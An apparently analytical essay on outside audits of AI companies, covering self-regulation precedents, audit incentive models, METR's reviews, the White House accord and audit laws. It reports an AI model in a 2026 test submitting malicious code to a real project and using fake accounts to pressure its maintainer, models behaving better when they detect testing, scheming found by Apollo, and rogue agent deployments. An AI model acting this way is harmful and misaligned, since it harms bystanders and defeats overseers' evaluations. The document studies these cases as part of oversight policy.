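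Many of the violations that firms disclosed were fairly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those that regulators found. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports their finding that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. An AI company under a similar policy might report that a safety document was late but not that its model had attacked another company's website.

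Regulators may still learn something about a firm from the small violations it reports. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement effort away from these firms, and the improvement suggests that they were right to do so.

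In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that accidental toxic releases fell at facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of a decline at facilities with a history of violations. A regulator that eased scrutiny equally for every firm that reports would therefore ease it for some that had shown no improvement. It would be safer to offer AI companies lower penalties when they report an incident, but to keep inspecting those with a poor record.

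### Who relied on the result, and what failing cost

The schemes differed in who used the result and in what happened to a firm that fell short.

| Scheme | Who relied on it | Could a firm fail? | Cost of failing or leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British company audits | Credit raters and lenders | Yes, the auditor could criticise the accounts | A worse credit rating for dropping the audit | Companies that kept the audit got better ratings |
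| TRUSTe seal | Website visitors | Yes, at entry; almost never afterwards | Loss of the seal | Sites with the seal were worse than others |
| BBBOnLine seal | Website visitors | Yes, after a closer examination | Loss of the seal | Sites with the seal were perhaps better |
| Responsible Care | The public and officials | Hardly, since members graded themselves | Expulsion, which never happened | Members improved more slowly |
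| EPA audit policy | The regulator | Yes, a report had to meet set conditions | The usual penalty | Reporting firms improved, mainly those with clean records |

The schemes worked better where the people relying on them knew how to read them and had something to lose. A bank that misjudges a borrower loses its own money, and it sees hundreds of loans succeed or fail. A website visitor may never learn which site sold an email address. This pattern isn't proof, because there are only five schemes and they differ in many other ways. It is consistent with the laboratory finding that people are too trusting when they get no repeated feedback.

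A simple example shows why the consequences of failing matter. Suppose a website seal costs $2,000 a year and brings in 1,000 extra registrations. An honest shop earns $3 from each registration, so it gains $1,000 after the fee. A site that sells its users' addresses earns $10 from each, so it gains $8,000. If the certifier checks nothing, the dishonest site has a stronger incentive to apply.

Now suppose the certifier catches a dishonest applicant with probability *d* and keeps the fee, while honest applicants always pass. The dishonest site's expected gain is

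10,000 × (1 − *d*) − 2,000,

which stays positive until the certifier catches 80% of dishonest applicants. Few auditors of complex systems could promise that. But if the certifier publishes its refusals, and a published refusal costs the site $30,000 in lost business, the expected gain becomes

10,000 × (1 − *d*) − 30,000 × *d* − 2,000 = 8,000 − 40,000 × *d*.

The dishonest site now doesn't apply if the certifier catches more than 20% of dishonest applicants. Even a mediocre auditor can deter bad applicants if failure is public and expensive. Most of this deterrent effect disappears if an AI company can withdraw quietly before the report is published, as each company in METR's 2026 review could.

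Heavy penalties also deter honest firms if the auditor makes mistakes. If the certifier wrongly fails 5% of honest shops, an honest shop that applies has a 95% chance of earning $3,000 and a 5% chance of losing $30,000, and it pays the $2,000 fee either way. On average it would lose $650, so it doesn't apply. A scheme can therefore punish failure severely only if its auditors rarely fail a firm that deserves to pass.

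The American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, can penalize a plant without fining it, by passing its assessment to the government regulator. King and Lenox report that it has done this twice. The regulator then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Such a body can stay friendly with its members most of the time because they know it can report them.

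### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These studies needed many firms. Edelman studied half a million websites, and Lennox and Pittman studied more than five thousand companies. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced chatbots. If six of twelve developers had audits, one serious incident would change the incident rate of either group by 17 percentage points, so nobody could tell from those rates whether audits attract the safer developers. Far more lenders have credit models, and a study of them could look much like the accounting studies.

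Having few firms may also help because journalists and large customers can follow a dozen developers by name, whereas nobody could follow every small company in Britain. If auditors announced publicly which developers they had invited, a refusal would be easy to notice. But one careless developer can still hurt all the others. Lenox noted in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves.

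AI systems also change faster than company accounts. An accountant who audits a company's 2003 accounts is checking sales that can no longer change, but a chatbot company can change its model as soon as the auditor leaves.

The largest difference is in the standards. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules that lenders know. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, health, the environment and other fields, and found that nearly all had specific standards defining what the auditor examines. An inspector of organic food, for example, works from a federal standard. AI auditors have no agreed standard for what counts as safe enough, so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. Firms are therefore more likely to fail audits they should have passed, which raises the risk that severe penalties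 will drive honest firms away.

Loose standards also let a company choose the test that suits it. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Clearview was then facing legal action over how it had collected photographs of people's faces, and an accuracy test does not examine collection methods.

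## What AI companies have agreed to so far

AI companies have promised outside testing since 2023, but their public promises give little detail about who will test what. Private contracts settle that, along with how long a tester stays, what the tester sees and who can change the report before publication.

### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with independent experts, and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments did not specify who the testers would be or set a minimum for their time or access, so each company could decide whether it had done enough.

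Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, with 83% of the available points, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public. A company that hired outside testers but never mentioned it would score the same on outside testing as one that hired nobody. This method may be partly unfair on security, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. It is less unfair on outside testing, because a company can say who tested a model, and for how long, without helping attackers or competitors.

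### Contracts with outside testers

Most outside testing of advanced models now happens under contracts that AI companies and testers negotiate case by case. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations, but the companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for.

The company being audited has often controlled publication. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report. Sato, who works at METR, later told readers that the report left out details of a checklist on which OpenAI had confirmed facts about the model, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and background on an interim report. According to Sato, the missing material did not affect METR's conclusions.

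METR could publish its review of February and March 2026 without the four companies' approval. It examined "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down, and it expected that to change within months.

METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. A hospital looking for the safest of their chatbots would therefore learn little from the report, and a company that was better than the other three would gain little from taking part.

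METR has publicly criticised a company with which it has a friendly relationship. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research.

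This is roughly what a useful audit with mixed findings looks like. Anthropic could say publicly that METR agreed with its conclusion, while readers could see that Anthropic had not shown the conclusion to be true. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR published separate reviews of the original and the expected changes, so readers can see what the criticism achieved.

Other METR reviews have been much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one part of Anthropic's next risk report, on models that might act against their users' or developers' wishes in high-stakes settings. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed only minor points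 after hearing Anthropic's comments.

Apollo Research tests models for deception, and the public has usually learned of its findings through the developer's own documents. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version. It was up to Anthropic whether to publish Apollo's advice, and to its credit, it did so in its report on the model.

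The UK and US government institutes also depend on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Developers may decline the review, but a government body has its own budget and a reputation to protect, and it does not need developers as customers.

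### The test of Claude Mythos 5

One of these government tests went wrong in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had left the test environment connected to the internet and switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

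The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. To test whether the model had attacked because it took the scenario for an exercise, the institute told it in some replays that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. Yet when the institute asked it separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often answered yes.

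Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested, so the lower attack rate is hard to interpret.

Anthropic did not dispute what had happened. Its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Companies rarely describe their own products so harshly, and the description would probably have carried less weight if the public had only Anthropic's version of events.

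The case has limits as a model for audits. The institute had to investigate because its own test had affected a stranger's project, and its report covered its own mistake as well as the model's behaviour. The safeguards were off, so the test could not show how often the version that customers use would do the same. Still, a developer had let an outsider examine a model, and both sides published the embarrassing result within about three months.

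### Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Because rivals would want proof that a company had slowed down, he proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside some banks. He said Anthropic would start at once, whether or not other companies did.

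The evaluators would have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Critics immediately questioned whether evaluators who share an office with a company's staff can stay independent of them, and Gyges pointed out that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

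Anthropic has carried out at least part of the offer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had started talking to others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

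The October terms were more precise than the essay. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and could demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR could say publicly whether it thought a cut was justified, as long as it did not reveal the removed material. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. Сизов (2026) describes these terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

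The encouragement to talk may help auditors more than the laptops. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around thirty AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. Auditors mainly need people who can tell them which documents matter.

The first large result came three weeks later. METR had tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which no outsider could work out from the company's public products. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted free tokens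 from Anthropic but no money.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

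A figure of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed, and 2.9 would mean that Anthropic now makes nearly three years' progress in one. Readers would need to see METR's other evidence to judge which is closer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

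That reason is plausible and consistent with Amodei's own argument for slowing down, since a report that taught rivals how to speed up would undermine that goal. METR was also able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusion. They have to trust its judgement, and METR itself thought that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

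It is too early to tell how narrow the October categories are in practice. METR began this work a month before Amodei's essay, and it describes Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information, which is much broader than the terms announced on 15 October. The next assessment should be a better test if it takes place entirely under the new terms.

Wide access and full publication are hard to combine, because an auditor who sees more will have more to say that the firm wants to keep private. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing from it, whereas it removed a great deal from the November assessment. The most likely explanation is that the earlier reviewers had read one document, which contained few secrets they needed to repeat, while the embedded team in November had seen the company's research from the inside.

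The embedded team did use its access to disagree with Anthropic. On the same day, it published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August 2026 report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is serious, so a company's own view is least persuasive on whether a model has crossed it.

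### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who rely on talking to staff need to know that staff can speak to them safely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers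 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information that company rules forbid, or send it through the wrong channel. Whether Korbak did so depends on what the rules said and what he sent, and neither is public. If he followed the rules, OpenAI punished him for helping an outside check on the company. Otherwise, it had a reason to act, although it could have chosen a milder response.

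Whoever is right, a colleague who saw this happen may hesitate to answer an evaluator's next question. Auditors would find this hard to detect because they don't know what people have decided not to mention. A contract could reduce this reluctance by stating what employees may tell the auditor and promising that nobody will lose their job for a truthful answer. Anthropic's encouragement to its staff goes some way in this direction, but it doesn't protect them.

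### The White House accord

By autumn 2026, outside checks had also become part of national politics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside a test environment. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

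The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models and describes four layers of control, as set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into other systems.
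- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above, including the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Their agreement goes further than the 2023 promises in one respect, because it covers outside assessment of controls during training, while the earlier promises concerned tests of a model before its release. An outsider who assesses these controls has to look at how the company works, and will see models that the public may never use. The board committee is also useful, because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers whose work the auditor is examining.

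Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had made the 2023 commitments. Their absence matters even for the companies that did sign, because Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models through their cloud services. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic's controls work without learning how an Anthropic model behaves when Amazon supplies it to a customer. No Chinese developer signed either.

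The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text mentions that laws or regulations might follow one day. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

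It had no dates at first. After a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, the White House published deadlines, which Stan reported.

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
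| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Each company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, oddly a month before it needs to have any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Each company will use its own standards, so six auditors may check six different things. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

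The four layers and the deadlines do not specify what the auditor may see, who counts as independent, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The word "evaluator" is also vague enough that a company could pay a contractor to run a set of hacking exercises on one model and claim to have met the third layer. Such exercises reveal little about whether the company's controls work. Another company could bring in a team for a year with access to every model. Both could announce in January that they had hired an external auditor, and customers could not easily tell the difference. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would help, but the companies have not promised to reach any of them.

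Anthropic's arrangement with METR probably already meets most of the accord's requirements. The accord may still change something for a company that has never admitted outsiders, because it must now at least find an auditor and sign a contract. If it fails to, journalists can ask why on 1 January, whereas under the earlier voluntary arrangements nobody outside the company would have known to ask.

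### Hiring software in New York City

A commitment whose scope is unclear can fail even when it is law. New York City adopted one of the first AI audit laws in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that employers use to screen applicants for jobs or promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

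The auditor calculates the software's selection rate, the share of people it selects, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women for interviews, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a low ratio must publish it, but the audit law does not forbid further use of the software.

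The difficulty is that each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. The software's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or be able to overrule a human decision. A company whose software ranks ten thousand applicants, and whose recruiters then read the top two hundred applications, can conclude that its recruiters make the real choice and that it needs no audit.

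In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and the notices to applicants from 13. Of the other employers, some may not use such software, some may use it but have decided that the law doesn't cover them, and some may be breaking the law. The title refers to the fact that outsiders can't tell which. Applicants therefore have no reason to think worse of an employer that has published nothing. Unravelling stops for the same reason when buyers can't tell why a firm is silent.

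An employer also risks little by not publishing its results. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, though these fines can add up. Publishing a bad ratio, however, could give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

The city's enforcement did not make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received hardly any, which is not surprising, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them. It had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

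## Incentives that customers, insurers and governments can attach

If an audit is worth too little to a firm, someone else can add a reward. In the earlier example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, an audit costs 10 and all buyers are sceptical, so the worst 20% of firms stay unaudited. Suppose an insurer gives audited firms a discount worth 5. The net cost of an audit falls to 5 and the cutoff, which is twice the net cost, falls to 10, so only the worst 10% of firms stay unaudited.

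Before the insurer's discount, a firm with a quality of 15 earned 5 with an audit and 10 without one. With the discount, it earns 10 if audited and would earn only 5 if not, because the firms that still refuse audits are worse on average. A small reward can therefore bring in many firms, as long as the insurer pays it only for real audits.

### When an empty audit earns the same reward

Suppose another auditor sells an empty audit for 1. This auditor reads a few documents, tests nothing and passes everyone. If the insurer accepts the certificate, every firm that would have stayed out buys one and gains 4. Buyers who can tell the two audits apart learn nothing from the empty one, so they pay these firms their average quality, *t*/2. A firm at the cutoff earns the same either way:

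*t* − 10 + 5 = *t*/2 − 1 + 5, and therefore *t* = 18.

The discount is on both sides of the equation, so it cancels out, and raising it from 5 to 20 would not bring in any more firms. The insurer could report that every firm had passed an audit, even though 18% had passed a meaningless one.

If buyers can't tell a real audit from an empty one, they pay every certified firm 50. A firm then earns 45 with a real audit and 54 with an empty one, so no firm buys a real audit.

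| Who gets the discount of 5 | Firms without a real audit |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| Only firms with a real audit | 10% |
| Firms with either audit; buyers can tell them apart | 18% |
| Firms with either audit; buyers can't tell them apart | 100% |

One way to avoid this is to make the reward depend on test results. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a firm pays a fee to enter a market and gets a licence whose value depends on how its model performs on test data. Ideally, a firm that breaks the rule expects to earn less than the fee and stays out, while a firm that follows it expects to earn more and enters, even though any single test can give the wrong result by chance.

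Singh and colleagues prove that for some rules, no reward based only on outputs can attract every firm that complies and no others. Suppose a lender's approval rates in two districts may differ by at most 5 percentage points. One of its models favours the north by 20 points and another favours the south by 20. Either model would fail on its own, but if the lender picks one at random for each application, the average rates are equal and it passes. Any such reward that keeps this lender out also turns away some lenders that follow the rule. A long checklist can create the same problem even if every item on it would work alone. An auditor with inside access could see that the lender was running two unfair models.

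### Purchasing

A large customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that hasn't been audited, as business customers already do when they ask for SOC 2 reports on data protection. US government agencies have long bought cloud services in a similar way through FedRAMP, a programme in which accredited outside assessors check a supplier's security. These checks mostly concern how well a supplier protects data and computers, so a hospital couldn't use them to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

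Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits of frontier AI in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A government could do this without a new law for the whole industry. A supplier that refused an audit would lose a government contract but could still sell to other customers.

The reward depends on the size of the contract. If a hospital group offers a chatbot company $20 million a year and the company keeps 30% as profit, it earns $6 million, enough to pay for a $600,000 audit. At the same margin, a start-up bidding for a $1 million contract would earn $300,000, which is the lowest estimate for a basic audit. It would probably not bid, and the hospital would have fewer suppliers to choose from. Buyers can reduce this problem by agreeing to accept the same audit, so a start-up can spread the cost over ten contracts.

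Purchasing rules have no effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers or uses its best models only internally. A small clinic has little power over a leading AI company, which does not need its business. Most buyers have little reason to demand tests for harm to third parties, though a defence ministry might.

### Insurance

An insurer can charge audited firms less, or refuse to cover the others. If it estimates that a chatbot supplier has a 4% chance each year of facing a $50 million claim, its expected cost is $2 million a year. If the chance is 3% for audited suppliers, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million, and the insurer can offer them a discount of up to $500,000 a year, about the price of a basic audit.

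If audited suppliers have fewer claims, an insurer can justify giving them a discount whether the audit made them safer or safer suppliers were more willing to be audited. But the discount prevents harm only if the audit made them safer. An insurer also loses money if it accepts superficial audits, so it has a better reason than most customers to read the report. Insurers need past claims to learn from, though, and there have been few so far.

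Many insurance policies were written before anyone thought about AI, and it may be unclear whether they cover harm from it. A firm that assumes it is covered has no reason to buy special insurance or the audit that comes with it. Some insurers have asked for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, whether they approve or reject them, and to buy only from frontier AI companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

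The AI Underwriting Company, where two of Brundage's co-authors work, has combined an audit with insurance. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An outside auditor checks the company that sells the agent, testers try to make the agent fail, and the certificate can help the company get insurance. The approach resembles SOC 2, an audit of data controls from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Buyers already know how to use a SOC 2 report, which should help the new standard spread. But accountants' experience with data controls doesn't show that they can judge an AI agent, so the quality of the audit depends heavily on the testers.

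Insurance also has limits. No insurer would promise to pay for a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so premiums cannot reflect the worst risks. Very large companies can pay ordinary claims themselves and may not need a policy. Others may cause harm that nobody can trace to them, so no claims follow and insurers offer no discount for preventing it.

### Protection from lawsuits

A legislature can reward an audit by protecting audited firms in court, an arrangement called a safe harbour. California considered one in Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The first version would have let the state's attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models and applications, with certification optional for developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the reward for certified developers as civil immunity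 for harm their AI caused. The law firm Pillsbury described it as an affirmative defence against certain claims, which the developer would have to raise in court.

The main argument for a safe harbour is that it lets a developer know in advance what it has to do. Without one, even a careful developer can't be sure how a court will judge it. A safe harbour also works as an incentive when customers ignore audits, and it covers harm to outsiders, who can sue even though they never bought anything.

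But the threat of those lawsuits also gives developers a reason to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $10 million. Better safeguards would cost $4 million a year and halve the chance, saving an expected $5 million a year. Without a safe harbour, the developer would buy them. If a safe harbour gave it full immunity, the safeguards would save it nothing, so it would buy them only if the auditor insisted. A thorough auditor would insist, but if the audit were superficial, the public would lose both the safeguards and the right to compensation.

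Brundage and colleagues want a much narrower safe harbour that would protect good-faith AI auditing and safety research only if the auditors follow established best practices. They also warn against a liability gap, in which someone suffers harm but nobody has to pay for it. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, discussing the early bill, warned lawmakers against creating expectations too soon about which rules should exist and who should certify that a company is making an honest effort.

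The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 no longer contains the immunity. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

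This reward is smaller, but it leaves the developer with a reason to be careful. If the audit reduces the chance of losing a lawsuit by a tenth, it saves the developer in the example $1 million a year, which may just cover the fee. The safeguards would still save $4.5 million and cost $4 million, so the developer would buy them. Nobody knows yet how much weight judges will give an audit, and the agency still has to identify the standards.

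A firm with few assets has less to gain from legal protection. If it owns only $5 million, it can lose no more than that, even if it causes $10 billion in damage. A firm also has less to gain if its victims can't prove what harmed them. For example, an applicant whom a credit model wrongly refuses may never learn enough to sue.

### Pledges with a penalty

Companies can also promise each other to be careful, but a company that keeps its promise may lose to one that doesn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two developers. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves faster, for example at 1.5. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they tie. An unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster.

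Suppose the prize is 100 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If both developers are safe, each gets 50. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is equivalent to earning 150 in the time a safe race would take. But it has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so its expected earnings are 60. The table leaves out the cost of precautions and income during the race, which are small compared with the prize.

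| A developer's earnings | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| If it is safe | 50 | 0 |
| If it is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But each would earn 50 if both were safe, compared with 30 if both were unsafe.

Han and colleagues argue that a regulator who punishes all unsafe behaviour can go too far. At these speeds, if the chance of disaster is below about 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads without outside pressure. The race needs a remedy only when the risk is between these figures, but nobody knows the true risk of a new technology in advance.

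Developers can therefore choose whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge counts only if both make it, and nobody punishes a developer that refuses. But if one refuses, a rival that was willing to pledge also races unsafely, so in the example the refuser gets 30 instead of 50. A developer does better to pledge and be safe, unless it can pledge and then cheat without being punished, which gets it 60.

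The penalty for cheating is a loss of speed. If the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5, and punishing it slows the honest developer only from 1 to 0.7, the honest developer wins. If punishing the cheat slows the honest developer by a full point, the honest developer stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues simulated a hundred developers who tended to copy whichever strategies earned most. Pledges worked well when punishment slowed the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little, but some cheats survived when it slowed the punisher a lot. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

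The White House accord includes a pledge but no penalty for breaking it. In this model, a company therefore has good reason to sign and then carry on as before. The model also assumes that developers notice when a rival breaks its pledge. In practice they would need something like an audit to find out, so a penalty for breaking pledges could make audits more valuable.

The model is less useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because it assumes that the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster but no one else is harmed. When Han and colleagues find that unsafe racing can be better for everyone, "everyone" therefore means only the racers. If a disaster could also shut down hospitals, the acceptable risk might be far below 33%.

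### Credit for cooperating with a regulator

A regulator can treat firms more leniently if they cooperate, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did for companies that reported their own violations. The European Union does something similar with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must still comply with the AI Act. Those that sign get a recognised way to show that they comply, while those that don't have to show it by other means and can expect more questions from officials.

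Developers of the most capable models who sign the code promise to have independent outside experts evaluate those models for serious risks. A developer can skip this evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been fully assessed, or if the developer looked early enough for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

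The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer an innocent explanation for having no evaluation. A public call makes that explanation easier to check, because evaluators who applied can say so. The clause also covers only evaluations of models, so an evaluator could meet it without checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. A developer can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

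### Laws that require an audit

Companies may also volunteer for audits because they expect a law to require them. If they already have audits that work, they can influence what the law will demand or argue that it isn't needed. The threat of such a law became more believable in July 2026, when Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its Senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

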